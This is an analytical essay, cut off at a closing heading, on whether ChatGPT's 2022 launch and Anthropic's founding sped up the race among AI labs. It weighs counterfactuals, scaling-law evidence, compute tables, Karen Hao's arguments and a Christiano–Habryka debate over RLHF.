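# Whether ChatGPT's Launch and Anthropic's Founding Sped Up the Race to Build Advanced AI

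## What happened, and what it means to speed up a race

OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, launched a rival chatbot, Claude, a few months later. People who work on AI safety and policy still disagree about whether launching ChatGPT and founding Anthropic made AI development faster or more competitive than it would otherwise have been, and by how much. Many of them expect advanced AI to be dangerous if it arrives before anyone knows how to control it, so even a few months' difference can matter to them.

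Both companies, like Google, are frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the most capable level that exists. In this debate, a race is competition in which each lab goes faster, or takes less care, because it fears being overtaken. Acceleration is any change that makes a stage of AI development arrive earlier than it otherwise would have. Cheaper chips could accelerate AI without a race, and a race could make labs careless without accelerating AI.

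### The sequence of events

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a design for neural networks (programs that learn patterns from data) that nearly all large language models have used since. In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It could write fluent text and pick up new tasks from a few examples, which was strong evidence for scaling, the practice of improving a model by training it with more data, parameters and computing power.

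Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president for research, had helped discover the regularities behind scaling. He and six senior colleagues resigned in late 2020 and founded Anthropic in early 2021, and seven more OpenAI staff soon joined them, according to Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*. The founders worried that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports.

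Anthropic trained its first Claude in 2022 and held it back for safety work. Perrigo writes that training finished that summer, while a Reuters report that Daily Sabah carried in June 2026 dates the first version to early 2022.

OpenAI then released ChatGPT as a free "research preview". The company had built it by further training an existing language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. According to a press account that Willison (2023) quoted, OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days.

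By late December 2022, Google's management saw ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search business, according to a New York Times report relayed by SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022). In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to its Bing search engine. In March, Google opened access to its own chatbot, Bard, Anthropic launched Claude, and OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT. Google introduced Gemini, the model family it still develops, in December 2023, according to a history of ChatGPT in the Telugu newspaper Sakshi, *చాట్జీపీటీకి నాలుగో పుట్టినరోజు*.

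OpenAI's lead did not last. Claude 3, released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable model on the market. Reuters, however, dates the turning point to late 2025, when Anthropic released a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" of his own and delayed other projects to improve ChatGPT, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

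OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were close together by late 2026. All three released new flagship models within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Which company leads depends on the measure. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks above OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the combined index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with one of Google's new models close behind Astra, according to *ChatGPT四岁了，OpenAI却迎来最糟糕的一年* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter that compares OpenAI and Anthropic, puts their models level on score but Anthropic's annualised revenue higher, at $81 billion against roughly $70 billion. ChatGPT still has about 1.2 billion weekly users. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut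 after record IPO* (2026).

Both chief executives now also call for restraint. Altman marked ChatGPT's fourth anniversary by asking for limits on AI capabilities, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Amodei wants legislation that would slow the most advanced work.

### Five things that can speed up

Someone who says that ChatGPT or Anthropic "accelerated the race" could be talking about any of five quantities. People often confuse these quantities because they tend to change together, but evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

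1. **Releases come earlier or more often.** This is the easiest to observe, because a product launch has a date. It covers only what the public can use, and a lab may have had the model for months.

2. **More money and computing power go into AI.** The usual yardstick for a single model is its training compute, the total number of calculations used to train it, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations, each one a piece of arithmetic). Money is a rougher guide. Amodei told Perrigo only that Claude 3 had cost somewhere between $30 million and $300 million to train, a tenfold range from the person best placed to know.

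3. **More companies compete.** The difficulty is in deciding when a company starts to count. Anthropic existed in 2021, had a model in 2022 and a product in 2023, and on the Reuters account it needed about three years to catch up with OpenAI. Nor is every company in the AI business a frontier lab. Apple, for example, has turned to Google's Gemini models for its future AI features, as Shivam (2026), in *AI in 2026*, describes, so it adds to the demand for frontier models without adding a developer of them.

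4. **A given capability arrives sooner.** Here one fixes a level of ability, say writing working software from a description, and asks when some model first reaches it, whether or not anyone outside the lab can use that model. This is the measure closest to what worries people about AI timelines, the estimates of when AI will be able to do most of the work that people do. It is also the hardest to observe, since labs don't always disclose what they have.

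5. **Labs take less care before release.** Care includes the time a lab spends on testing, the standard a model has to meet, and the willingness to hold it back if it falls short. The New York Times report on Google mentioned that the company might let small groups of users try early prototypes under lower trust and safety standards. Care can increase too. Amodei announced in November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

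ChatGPT's launch is an example of how one measure can change while another doesn't. OpenAI (2022) stated in the launch announcement that ChatGPT came from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. If OpenAI had waited until spring 2023 to launch it, the release would have come several months later, but the date when a language model of that general ability first existed would have been the same.

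The RLHF stage made the model much better at conversation, so someone who defines the capability as "holds a useful conversation" would pick a later date than someone who looks at the underlying model. None of this applies to later capabilities, which the launch could still have brought forward by attracting money and talent.

### Compared with what?

To say that a decision sped up the race is to say that the race would have moved more slowly if the decision had gone the other way. Comparing the years before and after a launch does not show what would have happened without it. If investment rose after November 2022, some of the increase might have happened without ChatGPT's launch, and only the rest is an effect of the launch.

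To judge whether an event sped up the race, we have to compare what happened with a specific alternative, and there is usually more than one candidate. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. "No ChatGPT in November 2022" could therefore mean a delay of under four months. It could also mean that OpenAI never offered the public a chatbot and kept selling its models to software developers, which would be a far bigger change to history. Two people can agree on every fact and still give very different estimates of the speedup because they have different alternatives in mind. There are several alternatives for Anthropic too, since its founders might have stayed at OpenAI, joined Google, or set up a research institute that trained no large models.

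Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing at about the same time. A substitute may come later or do something slightly different, but a fully replaceable launch changes only the name on the product. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes "a world with a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", and the more such actors there are, the more replaceable any one of them looks. But he concludes that the way each of them builds AI matters enormously. Both can be true, because a lab could be highly replaceable on the date of a capability and hardly replaceable on the care it takes before release, or the reverse. Replaceability therefore has to be judged on a particular one of the five measures.

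An outcome is overdetermined when it has several causes, any one of which would have been enough. If two stones hit a window at the same instant, each hard enough to break it, the window would have broken even if one had missed. Similarly, if cheap chips and commercial rivalry, for instance, were each enough to start the AI race, there would have been a race even without ChatGPT.

Even if the race was certain to happen, the launch could still have made it start earlier, just as a window that was bound to break might have broken a moment later, or in a different pattern, without one particular stone. There is also an old puzzle about who is responsible when several people throw stones at a window, since each can truthfully say that it would have broken without him, even though somebody broke it.

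### A shift in dates or a change in speed

If a launch did bring AI developments forward, how much that matters in the long run depends on whether it moved the dates once or changed the rate of growth.

Suppose Lab A releases a chatbot in November, and that Lab B would otherwise have released a similar one four months later. Suppose also that the investment, chip orders and new models that followed Lab A's launch would have followed Lab B's at the same intervals. Lab A's launch then causes a one-off shift, in which every later milestone arrives four months earlier than it would have, whether that milestone is one year away or ten.

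Now suppose instead that the launch permanently raised the industry's growth rate, so that the training compute of the largest models quadruples every year when it would otherwise have tripled. If compute grows g-fold a year, it takes ln M / ln g years to grow by a factor of M, so the time gap between the two histories widens as compute grows. The figures below come from that formula and, like the example, are invented.

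| Growth in training compute since the launch | Time gained by a one-off shift | Time gained if compute quadruples each year instead of tripling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4 months | about 5 months |
| 100 times | 4 months | about 10 months |
| 1,000 times | 4 months | about 16 months |

In the faster history, the tenfold mark comes about twenty months after the launch, and at that point the two cases are almost impossible to tell apart. They differ noticeably only later, after many other events that could also have changed the rate. So early evidence that a launch gained a few months is not enough to determine which kind of effect it had.

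A gain can also shrink. If chips had kept accumulating while nobody launched a chatbot, there would have been a hardware overhang, a stock of chips available but not yet used for AI, and a late start could have led to very fast progress. Lab B's world would then catch up with Lab A's, and the four months might shrink to one or zero. Any estimate in months is incomplete without a view on whether the gap stays constant, widens or closes.

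### Why the two decisions are hard to separate

ChatGPT's launch may have depended partly on Anthropic's founding. According to the Reuters account, rumours of Anthropic's unreleased chatbot pushed Altman to hurry ChatGPT out in two weeks. If that is right, ChatGPT would have appeared later or in another form without Anthropic, and adding separate estimates of the two events' effects would count the same weeks twice.

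ChatGPT's launch may also have affected Anthropic. Perrigo describes ChatGPT as setting off "a frenzy of hype and investment", and by 2024 Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion from investors including Amazon and Google. Some of that money might have come later, or not at all, if the public had never seen a chatbot. Anyone estimating how Anthropic's founding affected the race therefore has to decide whether to assume that ChatGPT would have launched on the same date without Anthropic.

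## The view that ChatGPT's launch set off the race

The case that ChatGPT's launch set off the race starts from the order of events. OpenAI had sold software developers access to its language models since 2020, but the largest investments and the hurried rival products came only after it gave the public a free chatbot. People who hold the launch responsible think this was no coincidence. At its strongest, their argument has five steps:

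1. The launch showed that a very large public wanted to use a language model. This concerns release dates, because any lab with a finished model now had a reason to put it on the market.
2. Executives and investors who saw this demand approved budgets that research results had not persuaded them to approve. This concerns money and computing power.
3. Each company then reacted to the others' products and spending. This concerns release dates again, and also the dates at which new capabilities arrive, if the extra spending produced better models sooner.
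4. More companies entered, some of them less careful than the ones already there. This concerns the number of competitors and the care they take.
5. Governments found AI harder to regulate, because a bigger industry could resist harder and every company could point to a rival who would gain. This concerns care, since a law can oblige all the labs to be careful at once.

The launch could have sped up AI development even if it had no effect on regulation, but little of the argument would remain if it hadn't loosened budgets. To show that capabilities arrived sooner, the argument must also assume that spending more on computing power speeds up their development. The evidence for scaling makes this assumption reasonable, but how much sooner they arrived is a separate question.

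### An old model and a new audience

OpenAI's staff did not expect the demand for ChatGPT, as their low bets on its first week showed. It had 100 million users after two months, according to Wink's *Empire of AI* (2025), a reader's notes on journalist Karen Hao's book of the same name.

The public was getting excited about GPT-3.5, which, according to Wink's notes, was not very different from a model that had been available for two years. OpenAI already had a much stronger model, GPT-4, which it had been preparing for release since August 2022. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%.

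ChatGPT made GPT-3.5 easier to use. OpenAI later tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF, the training that makes a model conversational, and the average score rose from 73.7% to 74.0%. If RLHF added as little to GPT-3.5's knowledge, researchers learned almost nothing from ChatGPT about what language models could do. Its launch did show executives that people would use them.

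Evidence soon emerged that ChatGPT was worth paying for, though curiosity could have explained the crowd in its first two months. In *You say you want AI revolution* (2023), the technology analyst Azhar described an experiment by Harvard Business School and Boston Consulting Group on nearly 800 consultants, half of whom had help from ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT worked 25.1% faster on average, and the quality of the weaker half's work rose by 43%.

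### Karen Hao's argument against inevitability

Hao, the first journalist to profile OpenAI, gives the fullest version of the view that none of this had to happen. Her argument begins well before November 2022. In her prologue, which the bookseller Porchlight reprinted as *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, she describes AI as a collection of technologies whose development depends on ideology, hype and commerce as well as technical merit. In her view, large language models, one branch of AI, came to dominate through "thousands of subjective choices" by the few people with the power to make them.

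OpenAI's bet on scale was the choice that mattered most. In *A Conversation with Karen Hao* (2025), Hao explained to Arjomand that OpenAI's founders wanted to be first, but nobody can schedule a scientific breakthrough. With enough money, though, a company can plan how quickly it will build larger computers and feed more data to existing techniques. Hao calls this approach "intellectually cheap". Once OpenAI adopted it, money became the bottleneck, which is how she explains the for-profit arm OpenAI created in 2019.

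Hao thinks few others would have made the same bet. She told the climate news outlet Drilled that before ChatGPT, AI research was moving in the opposite direction, towards "tiny AI" that needed little data. In the book, she argues that GPT-3 interested researchers in 2020, but neither Silicon Valley nor Chinese firms committed very large sums to scaling until ChatGPT. Wink reports that a Chinese researcher told her nobody outside Silicon Valley would have received over $1 billion without a clear purpose for it.

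In Hao's account, the other companies followed OpenAI's path after ChatGPT, which made it hard to leave. Technology giants raced to build at larger scale than one another, and companies that had once paid for wide-ranging exploratory research could no longer afford it. The number of researchers independent of the industry fell, and young scientists took up the dominant approach to make themselves employable. In her view, AI's path can look inevitable from 2025 partly because the alternatives had lost their funding.

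She is answering Altman's often-made argument that if OpenAI did not race towards superintelligence, Google or China would. She replies, in a line Wink quotes, that "everything OpenAI did was the opposite of inevitable". She has since made the same case in interviews, for instance telling The Diplomat (2025) that AI's present direction is a product of human decisions. A review in The Nation (2025) highlights the same theme, describing the pursuit of scale as an ethos that spread from OpenAI to the rest of the industry.

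Hao treats two decisions together, OpenAI's bet on scale and its launch of ChatGPT, and she has more to say about the bet. Her best evidence about the launch is the contrast with GPT-3, which is about as close to an experiment as this history comes. OpenAI released broadly similar technology both times. Developers showed interest when they were offered GPT-3 in 2020, but the whole industry changed its budgets after OpenAI offered a chatbot to everyone in 2022.

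Comparing the period after ChatGPT's launch with 2020 doesn't isolate the launch's effect, because other things had changed too. Azhar points out that the technology industry thrives on new platforms, and that by 2023 cryptocurrency was "a bust" and the metaverse still a pipe dream. Investors looking for a new platform may have needed less persuading than in 2020.

Research results also freed some money before ChatGPT. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, and Wink notes that a demonstration of GPT-2 was enough to win Bill Gates's approval. After ChatGPT, Microsoft invested $10 billion. So the claim about budgets is right about size, since a popular product raised about ten times as much as a research demonstration.

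The Chinese researcher's remark also needs qualifying. OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in funding in 2015, but according to Wink's notes, only about $130 million arrived. Silicon Valley was less willing to fund a project with no clear purpose than the announcement suggested, and large Chinese companies could presumably have matched the amount OpenAI received.

They did spend money on AI, but on other things. The South China Morning Post traces a surge in state and private funding for Chinese AI start-ups to 2018, when President Xi Jinping held a Politburo study session on AI. In 2022, one start-up used its money to launch a household robot that plays Chinese chess. This fits Hao's account quite well, although she said in *The AI Industry Is Building Modern Empires with Karen Hao*, an episode of the podcast Analyse Asia, that she is not an expert on China's AI industry.

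Hao's alternative history puts the turning point even earlier. When Arjomand asked what she would change if she could rewind time, she chose the early years of social media, when strong privacy and transparency laws could have stopped companies from piling up data and learning to build supercomputers. But weak laws favoured Google and Meta as much as OpenAI. If they made the boom possible, they did so for several companies, which counts against the idea that only OpenAI could have started it.

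### How the money moved

Azhar had made a simpler version of the argument by late 2023. In his account, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Apple all underestimated what ChatGPT would do and then "feverishly chased" it. Alphabet reorganised its AI staff and rushed out products, Meta released a series of models that anyone could download, and Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's investment illustrates the argument well, because a company with no leading model of its own reacted to OpenAI's success by funding a competitor.

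Companies in China reacted similarly, although most people there had never used ChatGPT. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, told Fortune (2024) that Americans had had their ChatGPT moment 17 months earlier but that Chinese users were still waiting for one because no Chinese chatbot was good enough. Baidu and ByteDance were already investing heavily in models, so it seems that proof of demand in America was enough to persuade companies to invest before they had it from their own customers. But the Chinese government was also offering financial and policy support, and it guaranteed domestic firms a huge market by barring foreign models, so some of the spending might have come without ChatGPT.

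Companies sometimes moved resources to chatbots from other AI work. Hao reports that when Baidu was racing to build its answer to ChatGPT, employees who used AI to look for new drugs had to suspend their research and give up their computer chips to the chatbot project. Baidu sped up its work on language models by slowing other AI research, so counting only the spending on chatbots will overstate how much the launch added to AI as a whole.

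### What OpenAI's forecasters predicted

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it wrote that it was itself concerned about "acceleration risk", meaning that racing could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring AI timelines forward. It gave this concern as one reason it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before the launch.

OpenAI recruited forecasters for their track records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changing the timing, publicity or sales method of the GPT-4 launch would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk. The forecasters predicted less acceleration if OpenAI waited a further six months, or if it publicised GPT-4 more quietly than it had GPT-3.

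OpenAI reported the direction of these two effects but not their size, the indicators, the number of forecasters or how much they disagreed. Readers therefore can't tell whether the forecasters expected a delay to slow releases, spending or capabilities, or whether they expected six more months of waiting to hold the field back by six months or by two weeks. OpenAI also asked the forecasters about commercial terms but did not report their answers. It called its approach experimental. No one can check the forecast about timing, because OpenAI launched GPT-4 without the further delay.

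Despite these gaps the exercise is useful evidence, partly because of where it comes from. A company has little reason to exaggerate the harm its own product might do. (It had some reason to mention the problem, since it was explaining how careful it had been.)

The forecasts were about GPT-4, but OpenAI added an observation that probably reflects ChatGPT. It wrote that recent launches, which it did not name, had shown that quiet publicity has only a limited effect in reducing acceleration when a new capability is easy to use. ChatGPT fits this description closely, since OpenAI presented it as a research preview and Altman announced it with what Azhar calls "an innocuous tweet". If OpenAI was right, it could have done little to soften the effect on its rivals once it had decided to let everybody use ChatGPT.

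OpenAI separately analyzed GPT-4's likely effect on international stability. It concluded that the most probable effect abroad was greater demand for competing products, which is roughly what Lee later described in China. It also listed factors that could intensify acceleration, including government innovation policies, informal sharing of know-how between scientists, and export control agreements. Export controls may have had this effect in China. Hao told Analyse Asia that American limits on chip sales had pushed Chinese companies to find much more efficient ways of building models, which they then gave away.

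### Newcomers, caution and the law

The number of competitors grew after ChatGPT's launch. Hao told Analyse Asia that every billionaire now has an AI start-up, and she told Arjomand that almost every senior leader in OpenAI's history had left to form a rival. After the launch, Elon Musk founded xAI, Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab and Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. But Hao attributes the departures to ego, clashes with Altman and disagreements about how to develop AI responsibly. Anthropic's founders had left over similar disagreements nearly two years before ChatGPT. The launch may explain why investors backed the later companies so generously, but it doesn't explain well why their founders left OpenAI.

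Some of the evidence about how careful companies were predates the launch. Hao told Drilled that companies used to attract researchers by promising that they could publish their work, until OpenAI spread the idea that publishing might be dangerous. Other companies then found that they could keep secrets and still hire the best people, which left outsiders unable to check what the companies claimed about their models. OpenAI was arguing that publishing might be dangerous years before ChatGPT. The evidence about training data also predates the launch. According to Wink, OpenAI transcribed YouTube videos to train its models while Google, which owns YouTube, held back because of its own standards. A careful company in that position has to relax its standards or accept a disadvantage, whether or not there is a chatbot on the market.

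ChatGPT's launch changed the balance inside OpenAI. Hao told Tech Policy Press that one faction saw 100 million users as a reason to make more products, while another saw people using the tool in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways and concluded that OpenAI should slow down. The quarrel split the leadership. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, but he returned within days, and the more cautious faction lost. Hao told Analyse Asia that OpenAI has arguably accelerated since then, because the board no longer opposes its executives on principle.

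The step about regulation is the weakest of the five. Companies were citing foreign rivals to argue against regulation long before ChatGPT. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind China. Governments were already competing as well. Gordon (2023) reported talk of an "A.I. arms race" in the January after ChatGPT's launch, but the phrase referred to the contest between Washington and Beijing, in which the United States had already restricted sales of advanced chips.

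The launch also made many politicians want to regulate AI for the first time. Azhar writes that governments were moving slowly until late 2022, and then "ChatGPT woke everyone up". Within a year Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety and the UN set up an advisory body. In May 2023 Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency, safety standards and independent audits. Perhaps the industry later used its new wealth to defeat more rules than the new attention had produced, but that claim would require evidence that governments would have passed stronger rules without the launch.

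### Whether anyone else would have shown the same thing

Even if the launch revealed the demand and led companies to spend more, another company might have released an equally popular chatbot a little later, with the same effect. So the argument depends mainly on the claim that no other company would soon have done this.

This claim has some support. OpenAI's staff badly underestimated how many people would use ChatGPT, and on Azhar's account so did the biggest technology companies. A company that expects a small audience and a large risk of embarrassment has no reason to hurry. The GPT-4 forecasts also support the claim. Forecasters expected a further delay by OpenAI to slow others, which it would not have done if rivals had been ready to fill the gap completely. But these forecasts are weaker evidence about ChatGPT, because GPT-4 was far ahead of anything else on sale, while other labs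 had already built models comparable to the one behind ChatGPT.

But OpenAI did not foresee the demand either, and it launched anyway. A rival could have taken its place without better foresight, as long as it was willing to let anyone try its chatbot. Hao's point about money is weaker here than it is for the bet on scale. Perhaps nobody else would have paid for GPT-3 in 2020, but by November 2022 GPT-3 was more than two years old, and few companies were prepared to release such a model to the public. The November launch brought the race forward by more than about four months only if, without it, OpenAI would have dropped its idea of a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google, Meta, Anthropic and everyone else would have continued to withhold their chatbots from the public.

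## The view that the race was coming anyway

People who think the race was coming anyway note that by November 2022 the transformer had been public for five years, several companies had trained models at least as large as GPT-3, and OpenAI had a much stronger model it had not yet released. If they are right, ChatGPT's launch determined which company started the public boom and changed the start date by a few months. Hao's argument that few others would have bet on scale mostly concerns the years up to 2020. It applies less to ChatGPT's launch, because other companies had made the same bet by then.

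### A published recipe

OpenAI published its scaling laws in 2020, and they helped anyone who had to decide on a budget. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and it falls along a smooth curve as training compute rises:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training compute, c is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants (b is negative) that researchers estimate from small models. For GPT-4, OpenAI fitted this curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute, and it accurately predicted the final loss when the training run had barely started. A company that could do the same needed less boldness than OpenAI had shown, because it could use small experiments to estimate roughly how much a large training run would improve its model. But OpenAI also found that certain abilities remained hard to predict, so the curve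 was of little help in predicting which products a bigger model would make possible.

The cost of training large language models was also falling. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, puts the computing cost of GPT-3's final training run at about $12 million. Two years later, Meta paid about $1.7 million for the final run of OPT-175B, its replica of GPT-3. Much of the saving came from newer Nvidia chips, which were up to six times more efficient. By the time Meta released OPT-175B, DeepMind, Alphabet's London lab, had already found a better balance between model size and training data. Its Chinchilla model had fewer parameters than GPT-3 but was trained on more than four times as much text, and the same approach would cut the cost of matching GPT-3 to about a third.

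Several labs followed the recipe in the thirty months between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Most of the Western figures below come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which compares models of many sizes. The Chinese figures come from *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), which covers 26 models.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Training compute (10²³ FLOP) |
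|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | trained late 2020, published December 2021 | 280 billion | 5.5 |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | April 2021 | 207 billion | 0.7 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 245 billion | 3.5 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Lab | December 2021 | 260 billion | 3.1 |
| LaMDA | Google | early 2022 | 137 billion | 5.5 |
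| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion | 5.6 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 25 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | at least 1 |

The figure for Meta is the minimum that Rethink Priorities requires before it calls a model "GPT-3-like". The table converts the Chinese developers' compute figures from petaFLOP/s-days. For ERNIE 3.0 Titan, Ding and Xiao also list a total about seven times lower, but Baidu's researchers based the higher total on 2,048 chips running for 28 days.

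*Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its Gopher model, reports that the lab trained Gopher in November and December 2020. Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, therefore had a better model than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, but the public didn't hear about it for another year. Someone who followed only product releases would have thought OpenAI had no serious rival in 2021.

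Parameter counts made some Chinese labs look closer to GPT-3 than they were. In 2021 the state-sponsored Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) announced WuDao 2.0, supposedly a model with ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. Ding and Xiao found that it was a family of separate models, and that no paper clearly described one of the announced size. Huawei's team stopped training PanGu-α after 40 billion tokens (pieces of text), compared with 300 billion for GPT-3, and Ding and Xiao take this as a sign of limited computing power. Still, Inspur and Baidu both matched GPT-3's training compute within about a year and a half.

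All these models came after GPT-3, so they can't show what would have happened without OpenAI. Rethink Priorities concludes that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, but lacked the insight that such models would be useful and that scaling would improve them predictably. In the cases it studied, publicity about GPT-3 sped up development the most. It estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers, another organisation would have found the scaling laws or built a model with GPT-3's abilities about six months later, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. This is one researcher's judgement and the range is wide, but even 18 months is shorter than the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

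The claim that the race would have come without OpenAI depends on that estimate being roughly right. It is easier to defend the claim that the race would have come without ChatGPT's launch, because by November 2022 the other labs had already learned from GPT-3 what to build.

### The gap between ability and reputation

OpenAI was also already partway through six months of safety work on GPT-4 when ChatGPT came out. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes that work as repeated rounds of alignment training, in which OpenAI added a reward for safe behaviour to RLHF. Even without ChatGPT, OpenAI could have announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, up from the bottom 10% for GPT-3.5.

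Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had led OpenAI's work on training language models with human feedback, attributed ChatGPT's impact to a large gap between what language models could do and what people believed they could do. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) and the comments below it, he argued that people hadn't noticed the progress since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. Then OpenAI trained a model to talk directly to ordinary users and made it very easy to access, and a great many people corrected their beliefs at once. He thought this correction would have happened anyway, probably by the time GPT-4 came out.

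Christiano thought it reasonable to call the launch "a really destructive decision", but not to attribute all the investment that followed to it, since most of that money would have come anyway once people understood the models. He preferred to ask how much investment the launch had brought forward, and by how long.

His argument weakens the case that OpenAI should have waited. Models keep improving whether or not the public notices, so the longer the public goes without noticing, the bigger the surprise when it does. As with a hardware overhang, a delay could have led to some quiet months followed by a sharper acceleration.

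The word "probably" is the weak point in this argument. GPT-3 had been available to developers for more than two years without closing the gap, so better models were not enough. Christiano says ChatGPT went viral because OpenAI had trained it for conversation and made it easy to use, and a company can choose not to do either. If OpenAI had sold GPT-4 only to software developers, its bar exam score would still have made headlines, but there might have been no rush of users.

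There are two reasons to think the gap would have closed anyway. OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4, and some investors had already noticed language models. Christiano mentioned start-ups raising money at billion-dollar valuations and applications that earned hundreds of millions of dollars. But the application he named, the writing tool Jasper, had far fewer users than ChatGPT.

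On this account, if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it would most likely have launched something similar at another time. It doesn't follow that another company could have taken OpenAI's place.

### Could a rival have trained the same chatbot?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where Christiano's post appeared, disagreed with nearly all of this. He guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mainly because it set Google and Microsoft racing. He attributed most of its success to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

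He also denied that this outcome would have come about anyway. He wrote that a year and a half after GPT-3, no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF pipeline. The gap was actually two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had worked on RLHF at OpenAI.

If RLHF was essential and rare, a rival could not easily have taken OpenAI's place. The main alternative was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples of good answers. OpenAI used both methods for ChatGPT. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models*, human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the AI, and OpenAI combined these with the data from an earlier model, InstructGPT.

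The closest thing to a controlled comparison came from two OpenAI models available to developers. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that reviewers rated highest, and it trained text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with RLHF. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between the two, and he thought a chatbot trained only on good written dialogues would have had much the same effect on the world.

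Habryka replied that RLHF was much more flexible than supervised fine-tuning. He thought it made a chatbot easier to control, especially when stopping it from saying controversial things, which he saw as the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano agreed that supervised fine-tuning was worse, but he blamed the failure of earlier chatbots mainly on their much weaker underlying models.

Other commenters were also divided. One had tried several small Turing tests with text-davinci-002 and found its dialogue unimpressive, but ChatGPT seemed clearly better on the day it came out. Another found ChatGPT about as good as text-davinci-003, and more annoying. Nobody could be sure that RLHF explained any difference, because OpenAI might also have changed the training data between the two models. The definition of RLHF was also disputed. Some researchers call imitation of the highest-rated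 outputs a form of reinforcement learning, and by that definition text-davinci-002 had already gone through a kind of RLHF.

One commenter suggested, in what they called a "pretty uninformed" guess, that the two methods differ modestly in how often they produce good answers and more in how well they avoid bad ones. This seems the most useful idea in the exchange, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries mostly about bad answers. A rival without RLHF could have built an equally impressive chatbot and still been afraid to launch it.

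OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 fit this guess fairly well. RLHF barely changed the model's exam scores but greatly improved its results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods.

The argument then turned to John Schulman, whose team had built ChatGPT, as far as Christiano knew. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Christiano thought Schulman would obviously have done RLHF, or something equally good, without any earlier work by the safety researchers. Habryka thought Schulman was also motivated by safety, and guessed that he would have stayed away from RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

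Neither could prove what Schulman would have done. Habryka said he would be more impressed by RLHF teams at other organisations that had no connection with Christiano's work.

That is a sensible test of whether RLHF would have been invented without OpenAI's safety researchers, but it matters much less for the launch. By November 2022 the method was no longer a secret. Christiano and his colleagues had published their first results in 2017, finished their first project with language models in 2019, and then refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Geoffrey Irving, who had started the language-model team, had since moved to DeepMind, and Anthropic had trained Claude. Even if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT that November, at least two other labs would have employed people who knew how to make something similar. Habryka's argument bears on the decision OpenAI's researchers made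 years earlier to develop the method.

### Microsoft's chatbot as an accidental experiment

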